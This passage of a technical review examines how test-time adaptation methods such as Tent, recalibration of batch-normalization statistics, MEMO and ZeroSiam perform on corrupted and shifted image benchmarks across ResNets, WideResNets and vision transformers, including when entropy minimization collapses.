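Results for individual corruptions suggest why the two kinds of strength behave differently. With recalibrated statistics, the Instagram ResNeXt had only slightly lower error than the ordinary version on Gaussian noise (50.7% against 52.8%) and defocus blur (54.2% against 55.4%). Pretraining helped much more with fog (28.1% against 36.6%) and contrast changes (33.8% against 42.8%). Instagram photographs presumably include many hazy or low-contrast scenes but little heavy pixel noise.

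Entropy minimization helped most on the corruptions where pretraining had helped least. It cut the Instagram model's error by 12.1 points on Gaussian noise and 12.8 on defocus blur, but by only 4.0 on fog. Robust augmentation may have already reduced the errors from noise and blur, leaving fewer for entropy minimization to correct. AugMix deliberately avoids the operations in ImageNet-C, so this reduction would have to come from features that are more robust in general, not from training on the test corruptions.

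Entropy minimization helped the augmented ResNeXt mostly at the two highest corruption severities. On brightness changes, an easy corruption, it raised the model's error from 22.6% to 23.2%.

### Augmentation and the entropy step on other data

The same subtraction is possible with results from a later study, *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021), which ran Tent online on several robust models as a comparison for its own method. *MEMO* used one fixed setting for Tent, with the learning rate and batch size from the original Tent paper. The models included a ResNet-50 trained with moment exchange and CutMix, two augmentations that mix information from different training images, and RVT\*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness that contains batch normalization.

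| Model | ImageNet-C mCE: unadapted / recalibrated / Tent | ImageNet-R error (%): unadapted / recalibrated / Tent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 / 61.6 / 54.4 | 63.9 / 59.7 / 57.7 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 / 45.4 / 43.5 | 53.2 / 48.8 / 46.9 |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 74.8 / 60.9 / 54.0 | 64.5 / 61.6 / 58.7 |
| RVT\*-small | 49.4 / 44.3 / 46.8 | 52.3 / 51.0 / 50.7 |

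The result for DeepAugment and AugMix holds on ImageNet-C without separate tuning. Tent reduced error by 7.2 points beyond recalibration for the ordinary ResNet-50, but by only 1.9 for the augmented one. For the model trained with moment exchange and CutMix, the reduction was 6.9 points, almost as much as for the ordinary model. That training had hardly improved the model's mCE, so Tent's benefit seems to depend on how much robustness to corruptions the augmentation gives rather than on whether the model was trained with augmentation.

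The large difference in gains between the augmented and ordinary networks on ImageNet-C does not appear on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment and AugMix had lowered the unadapted error on ImageNet-R by more than 10 points, but Tent still lowered it by 1.9 points beyond recalibration, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary network. Including recalibration, the total gain was 6.3 points (12%) for the augmented network and 6.2 points (10%) for the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues used different batch sizes for recalibration and Tent, and kept part of the stored statistics when recalibrating, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

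Rusak and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet-D, which they built from an existing collection of photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches and other images. Their results are for self-learning, a term they use for both entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling, so the figures don't measure entropy minimization alone. On clip art, the relative gain was about 16% for the ordinary ResNet-50, the augmented ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2. On sketches, the augmented ResNet-50 improved by 13.9 points and the ordinary one by 9.0.

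One ImageNet-D result is also evidence against the idea that better initial predictions protect a model. On infographics, self-learning raised EfficientNet-L2's error from 77.9% to 94.3%. Rusak and colleagues attribute the increase to its poor initial predictions, but both ResNet-50s started with higher error and improved by about 5 points. Only the ResNets had recalibrated statistics, and this difference may have mattered more than the quality of the initial predictions.

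The ImageNet-C pattern reverses on CIFAR-10-C. Rusak and colleagues adapted WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer. Recalibration reduced the error of an ordinary WideResNet from 26.5% to 14.4%, and entropy minimization reduced it further to 13.3%. For one trained with AugMix augmentation, the same steps reduced error from 11.2% to 10.8% and then to 8.5%. Augmentation had removed nearly all the benefit of recalibration, but entropy minimization now removed 21% of the remaining errors instead of 8%.

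The two WideResNets differ in size as well as training, since the ordinary one has about 16 times as many parameters. A second, even larger ordinary WideResNet also gained 8% from the entropy step, so the ordinary result was not due to chance. The proper comparison, however, would be with a small ordinary network. Only the ImageNet-C results so far support the claim that augmentation makes entropy minimization redundant, and even there the augmented models improved slightly.

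### When Tent's settings are the limit

Tent helped RVT\*-small less than recalibration alone did on ImageNet-C, and it raised the model's error on ImageNet-A from 73.9% to 82.1%. The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in the same paper did much better on the same model, which suggests that the model had room to improve.

MEMO adapts to one image at a time. It makes dozens of altered copies of the image with AugMix, averages the model's predicted probabilities over them, and takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters to lower the entropy of that average. The model then classifies the original image and resets. The average has low entropy only when the model gives the same confident answer across the copies, so the objective encourages consistency as well as confidence.

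This lowered RVT\*-small's mCE from 49.4 to 40.6, compared with 46.8 for Tent. Consistency explains only a small part of the difference, because the mCE was still 41.2 when Zhang and colleagues minimized the average entropy of the individual copies, which rewards confidence alone. Most of the improvement over Tent must therefore come from the altered copies, the resets, the choice of parameters and the optimizer. They also tried other optimizers and settings for Tent on this model, but these generally made its results worse. A small gain from Tent can thus reflect a poor match between method and model, even when many errors are correctable.

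Large-scale pretraining made MEMO more effective on ImageNet-A. MEMO lowered the error of an ordinary ResNeXt-101 from 90.0% to 84.3%, a relative reduction of 6%, and that of the version pretrained on Instagram images from 54.9% to 43.2%, a relative reduction of 21%. Averaging predictions over the altered copies of each image, with no gradient step, gave errors of 83.2% and 49.1%. MEMO's error was therefore 1.1 points higher than averaging's on the ordinary model but 5.9 points lower on the Instagram one. Zhang and colleagues left out recalibration for the Instagram version because even a mild form of it, using a single image, raised the error to 58.9%.

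Tent raised the error of all three robust models on ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues point out that the images in this dataset are difficult but share no corruption that could be detected from a batch. Recalibration alone, before any gradient step, raised the error of RVT\*-small from 73.9% to 78.3%. This may help explain why EfficientNet-L2, which kept its stored statistics, improved on the same dataset.

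Networks without batch normalization gained less from entropy minimization in tests by Rusak and colleagues. Entropy minimization raised the error of a pretrained BigTransfer ResNet-50, which uses group normalization, from 55.0 to 56.4 mCE on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, they compared two small WideResNets, one with group normalization and one with batch normalization. The group-normalized network had lower error before adaptation (18.6% against 25.8%), but adaptation reduced its error by only 0.6 points at best, while the batch-normalized network's error fell to 13.1%.

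They also adapted a small vision transformer pretrained with DINO, which trains a model on soft labels it generates itself. Its mCE fell from 62.3 to 51.8 when they updated only scale and shift parameters, and to 43.5 when they updated every weight. They used DINO's own objective for the adaptation, so the results show that the transformer could be improved, but not that minimizing entropy would have improved it.

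### Accuracy across many adapted models

Comparisons of a few checkpoints depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead looked for a trend across more than 30 architectures, using public checkpoints for ImageNet. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test images against its accuracy on shifted ones, using a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

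Without adaptation, accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly related to accuracy under some shifts. On data such as CIFAR-10 images with heavy Gaussian noise, models with 92% to 95% accuracy on ordinary images could score anywhere from 10% to 50%. After Tent, the relationship was almost exactly linear, with R² rising from below 0.4 to 1.0. The rate at which pairs of models agreed followed a matching line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on the shifted data.

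A simple model explains why a line should appear. Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes whose features have means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, and the shift only multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ². For a classifier with weights θ, the probit of its accuracy is θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ) on the original data and α/γ times that on the shifted data, so all such classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ.

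Kim and colleagues checked whether real networks come close to this on noisy CIFAR-10 images. They measured the cosine similarity between each class's average features on clean and noisy images, where 1 means identical directions. It averaged 0.69 without adaptation, 0.988 with recalibration and 0.990 with Tent. Recalibration accounted for nearly all of the improvement in alignment, which fits the small extra gain from entropy minimization on ordinary CIFAR models.

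The line implies that if two models are equally accurate on ordinary images but one copes much better with noise, adaptation should help that one less, because both reach similar accuracy afterward. A model's extra robustness to a corruption can therefore overlap with what adaptation provides. Higher general accuracy still helps after adaptation. Choosing the architecture that was most accurate on ordinary images after Tent came within 0.75 points of the best available result on ImageNet-C and within 0.03 points on CIFAR-10-C. Whether it makes sense to adapt a small model instead of deploying a stronger one depends partly on cost.

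However, a tight line doesn't mean that adaptation helps. On ImageNet-V2, the line persisted even though adaptation failed to improve accuracy or lowered it. Kim and colleagues ran Tent only on convolutional networks with batch normalization. For transformers they used SAR, a more stable relative of Tent, so their results can't be used to compare Tent's gain across the two kinds of network.

### What public checkpoints cannot isolate

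The three ResNeXt-101s are the closest to a controlled comparison because they share an architecture, but the Instagram-pretrained and augmented versions each differ from the ordinary one in several ways. Instagram pretraining used more images, a different mix of subjects, different labels and a longer training run. The augmented version used DeepAugment and AugMix together, so either one or the combination could explain its small gain from entropy minimization. None of these studies adapted a ResNeXt with both Instagram pretraining and robust augmentation, which would show whether Instagram pretraining still preserves the gain from entropy minimization when robust augmentation is also used.

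The larger Instagram model is also missing from the entropy results. Recalibration had made it worse, so it would have been the hardest test of whether the benefit persists as model size and pretraining grow together. EfficientNet-L2 can't replace it in this comparison because it differs from the ResNeXts in architecture, training data, training method and input image size (475 pixels on a side instead of 224).

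Starting error is another confounder. After recalibration, the augmented ResNeXt had an mCE of 38.0 and the Instagram version 51.6, so the augmented model might have gained less because it had fewer correctable mistakes, not because of anything specific to augmentation. EfficientNet-L2 gained 20% from an even lower starting error, which is evidence against this explanation, but one very different model isn't conclusive. Separating these explanations requires training the same network several times with one factor changed, as later controlled experiments on augmentation did.

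## Controlled experiments on training recipe and test difficulty

In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the same small networks on CIFAR-10 several times, changing either the length of training or the augmentation, and adapted each version to CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity.

Because adaptation is very sensitive to its settings, the experiments used the true labels of the test images to choose the learning rate and number of steps. In the episodic runs, the model could take up to 50 steps on each batch, and the version that classified that batch best was kept. The online runs used the combination of settings that worked best overall. These labels would not be available in deployment, so the results estimate the most that each method could achieve. If a model gains little even then, poor settings are unlikely to be the reason.

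### Training the same network for longer

In the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-26 with standard augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) and saved checkpoints throughout training, from poor to good. They adapted each checkpoint with recalibration, Tent and two other methods. Checkpoints that were more accurate on the corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterward. One of the other methods, SHOT, which rewards predictions that are individually confident but together spread over many classes, made some of the poorest checkpoints worse.

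Zhao and colleagues concluded that adaptation is more effective on better models. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because accuracy before and after adaptation would correlate perfectly even if adaptation changed nothing. They plotted these results without listing the values needed to calculate the gain. The harm to weak checkpoints is better evidence that adaptation needs reasonable initial predictions, but that result is for SHOT, not Tent.

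Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, weakened models differently, by adding random noise to their trained weights. They then adapted the models with four teacher-student methods, in which one copy of the model supplies the targets for training another. Weaker starting models ended with lower accuracy in most cases, which Sójka and colleagues see as consistent with the earlier result. But this finding, too, concerns final accuracy rather than the gain from adaptation, and it doesn't cover Tent.

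Zhao and colleagues also tested whether good features are enough for adaptation to help. They took a well-trained feature extractor and fitted its final layer on data with a skewed mix of classes. Tent cut the error from 12.6% to 7.0% when the test images had the same mix. It raised the error from 96.5% to 98.1% when they had a different skewed mix, and from 76.1% to 80.1% when all classes were equally common. In both cases where Tent hurt, recalibration alone did slightly worse (98.4% and 80.7%), so replacing the statistics caused the damage and the entropy step undid a little of it.

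### Changing the augmentation

In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the ResNet-26 with five augmentation policies: none, standard, standard plus MixUp, AugMix, and PixMix. MixUp blends pairs of training images and their labels, while PixMix blends images with fractals and other intricate patterns. They again saved checkpoints during each run.

Models trained with AugMix or PixMix were the most accurate on corrupted images before adaptation. Adaptation improved them only marginally, much less than it improved models trained with standard augmentation or none, but the fully trained AugMix and PixMix models were still the most accurate afterward. The pattern was the same in the online runs, on a small WideResNet and on CCT, a compact vision transformer. Zhao and colleagues adapted CCT with SHOT, so that result doesn't show how Tent behaves on a transformer.

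Their abstract says that good augmentation practice has "adverse effects" on test-time adaptation. This overstates the results. Robust augmentation reduced the gain from adaptation, but it did not make the adapted models worse, and someone who cares about final accuracy should still use it.

The two experiments seem to conflict, since better checkpoints adapted better but the most robust recipes gained least. The accuracy line that Kim and colleagues found after adaptation could reconcile them. It also held for networks stopped at different points in training. On CIFAR-10-C, the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary images had an adapted accuracy within 0.05 points of the best. If adapted accuracy mostly follows accuracy on ordinary images, longer training should raise it, while the extra robustness from augmentation should largely overlap with the benefit of adaptation.

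The following figures are made up to illustrate this:

| Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted, unadapted | Corrupted, adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, stopped early | 85% | 45% | 67% | 22 points |
| Standard, completed | 95% | 57% | 80% | 23 points |
| Robust augmentation, stopped early | 75% | 57% | 62% | 5 points |
| Robust augmentation, completed | 95% | 76% | 83% | 7 points |

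Within each recipe, the fully trained model has higher accuracy after adaptation than a partly trained one. Across recipes, the robust model gains far less from adaptation but still ends with the highest accuracy. The table also shows that comparing checkpoints with the same starting accuracy on corrupted images can be misleading. Two of these models start at 57%, but the robust one has had much less training and is a worse classifier in general, which would lower its adapted accuracy whatever its augmentation.

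Kim and colleagues did not vary augmentation, so this explanation extends the line beyond what they tested. It also can't be exact. AugMix and PixMix finished first, which ordinary accuracy alone could explain only if they were also better on ordinary images. Otherwise, they kept a small advantage that adaptation doesn't provide.

### Which part of adaptation augmentation replaces

Part of Tent's gain on these networks comes from recalibration, and in the episodic runs almost all of it did. In a separate comparison using a ResNet-26 with standard augmentation, Zhao and colleagues measured 44.3% error before adaptation, 27.5% after recalibration and 26.9% after episodic Tent. The entropy step contributed 0.6 points of the 17.4-point reduction in error, even though Zhao and colleagues used labels to pick the best of up to 50 steps. Online, where updates accumulate, Tent reached 21.7% error,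 and the entropy step contributed 5.8 points of the 22.6-point reduction.

The episodic augmentation results therefore mainly show that AugMix and PixMix overlap with recalibration. Rusak and colleagues' results fit this reading. The AugMix WideResNet they adapted had a total relative gain of 24%, compared with 50% for their much larger ordinary WideResNet, even though the entropy step helped the AugMix model more.

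Zhao and colleagues compared augmentation policies on a single small WideResNet, so model size can't explain the smaller total gain. On CIFAR-10-C, there is good evidence that robust augmentation makes most of recalibration redundant, but their plots don't settle whether it also makes entropy minimization less useful.

### A different method after matched augmentation

If training on altered images removed all the mistakes that adaptation can fix, no adaptation method should help afterward. Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested this in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) with their own method, TACT. It makes many altered copies of each test input and finds the directions in which their embeddings vary most. These directions presumably reflect irrelevant properties such as lighting or staining, so TACT removes them from the input's embedding and from the classifier's template for each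 class before predicting. It uses neither entropy nor gradient steps.

Liu and colleagues compared models trained with the alterations that TACT applies at test time with models trained without them. Of the three datasets, only Camelyon17 consists of photographs, which are microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. Birdcalls contains audio recordings converted to spectrograms, and CivilComments contains online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Higher scores are better.

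| Dataset and score | Trained without the alterations: before / after TACT | Trained with them: before / after TACT |
|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls, macro F1 | 22.74 / 31.14 | 29.86 / 30.57 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 62.31 / 70.17 | 74.09 / 77.27 |
| CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group | 55.38 / 71.80 | 64.60 / 68.84 |

TACT still helped, but its gain fell from 8.4 to 0.7 points on Birdcalls, from 7.9 to 3.2 on Camelyon17 and from 16.4 to 4.2 on CivilComments. The remaining gain on Birdcalls is smaller than the standard deviation over ten runs (0.96). Relative gains also fell. On Camelyon17, TACT removed 21% of the errors made by the model trained without the alterations and 12% of those made by the model trained with them.

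Liu and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the two approaches work together, and on Camelyon17 using both gave the best of the four scores. On CivilComments, however, the model trained without the alterations scored 3 points higher than the one trained with them. This is the opposite of the results with AugMix and PixMix, so robust training doesn't always lead to the best adapted model.

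Some benefit may survive because training reduces a model's average sensitivity to an alteration, while TACT measures the sensitivity that remains for each test input. Liu and colleagues also adapted a ready-made ViT-B/32, a vision transformer whose training had already used one of the augmentation policies they tested with TACT. With that policy, TACT raised accuracy from 41.83% to 43.29% on ImageNet-R and from 62.97% to 63.33% on ImageNet-V2. Tent added only 0.25 and 0.12 points, even though they used test labels to choose its settings. Adaptation could evidently still correct some of the transformer's mistakes, but Tent corrected very few of them.

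### Corruptions and natural shifts

Zhao and colleagues also kept the training recipe fixed and changed the test data. They used a ResNet-26 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for the larger images. OfficeHome and PACS each contain pictures in several styles, such as photographs, art, and either clip art or sketches. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of about 2,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered to resemble CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. The table gives error rates in percent.

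| Test data | Unadapted | Recalibrated | Tent, episodic | Tent, online | Relative gain, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 51% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 49.9 | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 70.3 | 61.9 | 25% |
| PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 22.7 | 43% |
| OfficeHome | 39.2 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 17.9 | −40% |

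Tent's benefit can differ widely between datasets with similar starting error. The unadapted models got about 39% of the images wrong on both PACS and OfficeHome, but Tent lowered the error by 16.8 points on PACS and only 1.6 on OfficeHome. Most of the difference came from recalibration, which lowered the error by 11.9 points on PACS and raised it by 0.4 on OfficeHome. The styles in PACS may differ more in simple properties, such as contrast and texture, that affect a network's averages.

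Tent increased the error on CIFAR-10.1 because of its recalibration step. Recalibration raised the error from 12.8% to 19.0%, much as it had hurt a ResNet-50 on the clean photographs of ImageNet-V2. Online entropy minimization then lowered the error to 17.9%. Across all six datasets, the entropy step reduced the recalibrated error by a relative 5% to 21%.

A version of Tent that kept the stored averages might therefore have helped on CIFAR-10.1, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one. MEMO, which adapts using altered copies of each image, lowered the error there from 12.8% to 10.8% when they reset the model after each batch. They used labels to choose the number of steps, which probably inflates that gain, but Tent had the same advantage and its error was still well above the unadapted model's.

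The entropy step can also outweigh the damage from recalibration. The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and a classifier can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. On the group of images the model handled worst, recalibration raised the error from 29.1% to 38.1%, and online Tent then lowered it to 24.2%. Zhao and colleagues caution that this improvement depended on choosing settings in a way that isn't practical without labels.

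### Milder and more severe corruption

In the cross-dataset comparison, the type of shift and its difficulty change together. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026) isolates difficulty better by adapting one ordinary WideResNet-28-10 to all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. The experiment used 10,000 images per combination, in batches of 200, and restarted from the original model each time. Tent took one step per batch at a fixed learning rate that was not tuned with labels.

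The next table shows error rates calculated from the published accuracies. The percentages in the "total gain" column are relative to the unadapted error, and those in the last column are relative to the recalibrated error.

| Severity | Unadapted | Recalibrated | Tent | Total gain | Gain from the entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.10% | 9.63% | 9.13% | 3.97 points (30%) | 0.50 points (5%) |
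| 2 | 18.66% | 11.67% | 10.88% | 7.78 points (42%) | 0.79 points (7%) |
| 3 | 25.08% | 13.50% | 12.45% | 12.63 points (50%) | 1.05 points (8%) |
| 4 | 32.36% | 16.62% | 15.21% | 17.15 points (53%) | 1.41 points (8%) |
| 5 | 43.51% | 20.44% | 18.58% | 24.93 points (57%) | 1.86 points (9%) |

Tent's total gain was more than six times as large at severity 5 as at severity 1. The model made more errors at severity 5, but this explains only part of the difference, because the share of errors that Tent removed also nearly doubled.

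Recalibration accounted for between 87% and 93% of the total gain at every severity. The entropy step produced about 50 more correct predictions per 10,000 images at severity 1 and 186 more at severity 5. Even on the hardest combination, the most severe impulse noise, recalibration raised accuracy from 27.08% to 63.73%, and the entropy step added 3.23 points. The relative gain from entropy minimization rose with severity, but only from 5% to 9%. This rise would be consistent with milder corruption leaving less to sharpen.

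An older result for one corruption shows a similar contrast between low and high severity. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2022), Tent reduced the error on snowy CIFAR-10-C images from 9.46% to 8.76% at severity 1 and from 21.93% to 13.93% at severity 5. These relative gains of 7% and 36% include the effect of recalibration. The gain did not rise steadily between those two levels, so severity is only a rough guide for any single corruption.

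The 2026 experiment probably understates the benefit of entropy minimization, because each combination allowed only 50 gradient steps. In a longer run without resets, Gaussian noise appeared twice, separated by 160 batches of other corruptions. Tent was 1.9 points more accurate than recalibration the first time and 3.9 points more accurate the second. On motion blur, an easier corruption for this model, Tent's lead grew only from 0.6 to 0.7 points. The ResNet-26 that Zhao and colleagues adapted online also gained more from the entropy step (5.8 points at severity 5), but its settings were chosen using labels.

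### Where adaptation did harm

Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 combinations: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Recalibration lowered it in the same six and on fog at severity 2. The unadapted model was about 90% accurate or better in these cases. The losses were small, and for brightness at severity 1, recalibration accounted for 0.79 points of Tent's 1.14-point loss.

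*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* attributes the rest of the harm to sharpening predictions that were already nearly right. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record the confidence of individual predictions, so it can't rule out other explanations. The entropy step also turned a loss into a gain on fog at severity 2.

A third method, EATA, is related to Tent but skips images it treats as unreliable or redundant. It also harmed seven combinations, but this adds little independent evidence because its accuracy differed from that of recalibration by only 0.09 points on average. The paper suggests that EATA's reliability filter was too strict. The redundancy filter is a more likely cause, because it discarded any image whose predicted probabilities had a cosine similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier predictions.

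With C equally common classes, that average is close to 1/C for each class, so its cosine similarity to any prediction is at least 1/√C. For ten classes the minimum is about 0.32, so the filter would discard almost every image after the first batch. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is about 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 would let some confident predictions through. EATA's near-inactivity in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether selective entropy minimization works.

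### When harder images reverse the pattern

Gains grew with severity on the WideResNet largely because recalibration corrected more of the damage. Zhao and colleagues also adapted a ResNet-26 with group normalization, which has no stored averages to replace, to CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Online Tent raised its average error from 30.9% to 36.8%, but the average hides a sharp split between corruptions:

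| Unadapted error | Corruptions | Effect of online Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, pixelation | Error rose on all five |
| 30.6% | JPEG compression | No change |
| Below 26% | Defocus, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion | Error fell on all nine |

Without recalibration, entropy minimization raised the error on Gaussian noise from 56.1% to 86.4% but lowered it on zoom blur from 25.1% to 16.4%. It helped where the model's initial predictions were fairly good and failed where they were poor. This supports the idea that better initial predictions make adaptation more effective, and is the opposite of what the WideResNet results would suggest.

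However, the relative gain did not keep rising as the corruptions became easier. It was 26% to 35% for the three blurs, which started at 20% to 25% error, but only 8% to 9% for brightness and contrast, which started at 12% to 14%. This would fit a peak at intermediate difficulty, but the type of corruption matters too, since snow and elastic distortion also started at 20% to 26% error and gained only about 5%.

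### Why an easy test set is only a partial stand-in for a strong model

The severity results do not show that a strong model would gain as little from entropy minimization as the WideResNet did at severity 1. A strong model on heavily corrupted images does resemble an ordinary model on mildly corrupted ones in some respects, since both make few mistakes and may make mostly confident predictions.

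The AugMix network that Rusak and colleagues adapted allows a rough check, because its average error over all severities was close to the ordinary WideResNet's error at severity 1:

| Model and test images | Unadapted | Recalibrated | After entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, severity 1 | 13.1% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| AugMix WideResNet, all severities | 11.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |

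The total relative gains were similar, at 30% for the ordinary model and 24% for the AugMix model, but they came from different steps. Recalibration removed 26% of the ordinary model's errors but only 4% of the AugMix model's. The entropy step then removed 5% of the ordinary model's remaining errors and 21% of the AugMix model's. Using the mild corruptions to predict the stronger model's behavior would therefore have badly misjudged the value of entropy minimization, even though the predicted total would have been about right.

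The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in size and the two studies used different protocols. But the protocol doesn't explain the whole difference, because Rusak and colleagues found that entropy minimization removed only 8% of the errors an ordinary WideResNet still made after recalibration. Averaged over the five severities, the 2026 study's error rates for the ordinary network match theirs before adaptation, after recalibration and after entropy minimization.

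One reason for the mismatch is that mildly corrupted images barely disturb the model's features, which remain as fragile as before, whereas robust training changes the features themselves. A robustly trained model is still tested at full corruption, and its remaining mistakes may be of a different kind.

The amount that noise disturbed class features also varied with the type of normalization. Before adaptation, Kim and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.69 for batch-normalized networks, 0.79 for networks without normalization layers and 0.94 for networks with layer normalization, with higher values meaning less disturbance. However, neither of the other two types matched batch-normalized networks after recalibration.

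Kim and colleagues suspect that most of the effect of a distribution shift on a batch-normalized network is in its stored statistics, where it is easy to correct, while in other networks the effect is spread across all the parameters. If so, a layer-normalized model could be fairly accurate on very noisy images and still make errors that Tent can't easily remove. Testing a batch-normalized network on easy images can't reveal this, because the shift is small and recalibrating the statistics can correct much of its effect.

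## Tests on vision transformers and ConvNeXt

Vision transformers use layer normalization, so any accuracy they gain from Tent must come from the entropy step. This makes them a more direct test of entropy minimization than batch-normalized models, where recalibration often produced most of the gain.

Swin and ConvNeXt, two newer designs, also use layer normalization. Swin is a transformer that compares patches mainly within small windows of the image. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers. ViT-Small and the Tiny versions of Swin and ConvNeXt have 20 to 30 million parameters, about as many as a ResNet-50, while ViT-Base and ConvNeXt-Base have nearly 90 million.

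Niu and colleagues compared a batch-normalized ResNet-50, a group-normalized ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, and ran Tent on ConvNeXt-Base. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) added ViT-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and Swin-Tiny. *SEVA* (Hu, Hu and Duan, 2025) used the group-normalized ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. The three papers report mostly identical figures, to the decimal, for Tent on the backbones they share, but two of the teams overlap, so the agreement shouldn't count as independent replication.

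### One corruption at a time

In the easiest setting, the model adapts to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, using shuffled images in batches of 64. The table gives accuracy at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions, with relative gains in brackets. SAR and ZeroSiam are stabilized variants of entropy minimization.

| Backbone | Unadapted | Tent | Tent's gain | SAR | ZeroSiam | ZeroSiam's gain |
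|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 18.0% | 42.6% | 24.6 (30%) | – | – | – |
| ViT-Small | 22.9% | 33.6% | 10.7 (14%) | 35.4% | 49.2% | 26.3 (34%) |
| ViT-Base | 29.9% | 47.9% | 18.0 (26%) | 54.3% | 62.6% | 32.7 (47%) |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6% | 25.1% | −5.5 (−8%) | 34.7% | 48.6% | 18.0 (26%) |
| Swin-Tiny | 31.3% | 29.5% | −1.8 (−3%) | 33.5% | 47.2% | 15.9 (23%) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 34.7% | 36.4% | 1.7 (3%) | 35.7% | 46.4% | 11.7 (18%) |

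Entropy minimization itself helped ViT-Base more than the batch-normalized ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 had the largest total gain from Tent, 24.6 points, but that includes the effect of recalibrating its normalization statistics. In one comparison, Niu and colleagues list its starting accuracy as 31.5%, the same figure that Ma and colleagues used, which probably already reflects recalibration. From that starting point, the entropy step added 11.1 points and removed 16% of the remaining errors. On ViT-Base, which started at nearly the same accuracy, it added 18.0 points and removed 26%.

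ViT-Base's starting accuracy is suspiciously low. This checkpoint was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, yet it does no better than the group-normalized ResNet-50 overall and much worse on brightness changes (54.7% against 69.2%). Ma and colleagues measured 38.8% accuracy for an unadapted ViT-B/16 at the same severity. A preprocessing mismatch, such as in how pixel values are scaled, could be the cause, and Tent would then be partly correcting it. This is speculation, but the low starting accuracy is a reason for some caution about ViT-Base's large gains.

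The learning rates also differ. Chen and colleagues ran Tent on ConvNeXt-Tiny at 0.000025, one-fortieth of the rate Niu and colleagues used for ViT-Base. Such small steps limit both the possible gain and the damage. ZeroSiam ran at five to ten times Tent's rate on every backbone, but the higher rate doesn't fully explain its advantage. Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal rates on ViT-Base, in a harder setting with images sorted by class, and ZeroSiam was still 11 to 28 points more accurate.

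### How collapse happens

The averages combine very different outcomes. On ViT-Base, Tent raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 9.4% to 42.4%, but lowered it on shot noise, which looks similar, from 6.7% to 1.4%. The model collapsed on shot noise, snow and frost. On the other 12 corruptions, average accuracy rose from 33.3% to 56.7%, a 35% relative reduction in error.

Niu and colleagues tracked Tent's gradient batch by batch on the group-normalized ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the gradient grew sharply, then fell almost to zero as the model began assigning every image to the same class. At severity 3, the gradient stayed in a steady range and accuracy improved. The gradient fell at severity 5 because fully confident predictions produce almost no gradient, which also means Tent cannot recover from a collapse.

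They also tracked two properties of the embeddings:

- Redundancy measures how strongly the different dimensions of the embeddings correlate with one another.
- Inequity measures bias toward particular classes. It is log C − H(p′), where C is the number of classes and p′ is the model's prediction for the average embedding of many images. An unbiased model should be almost completely undecided about that average, which would make the inequity close to zero.

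When Tent worked, inequity and redundancy both stayed low or stable. Before a collapse, inequity grew faster and faster, and then redundancy rose sharply. More severe corruption also raised both before any adaptation. On ViT-Base with Gaussian noise, redundancy rose by 3.1 between severities 1 and 2 but by 97.9 between severities 4 and 5.

In most of the eight cases that Niu and colleagues examined, the model collapsed into the class that its average embedding initially favored.

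They then tested whether taking a few gradient steps to reduce redundancy and inequity before running Tent would prevent collapse. On the ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, Tent alone lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 2.6%, but with six of these steps first, accuracy reached 33.5%. The steps may also have raised accuracy directly, but the result suggests that entropy minimization can fail because of a model bias that is quick to correct.

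Higher initial accuracy does not always make adaptation more effective. Adaptation raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 8.3% to 43.3% on images with impulse noise, but on images with frost the model started at 26.3% and collapsed. The distribution of a model's mistakes across classes may matter as much as their number.

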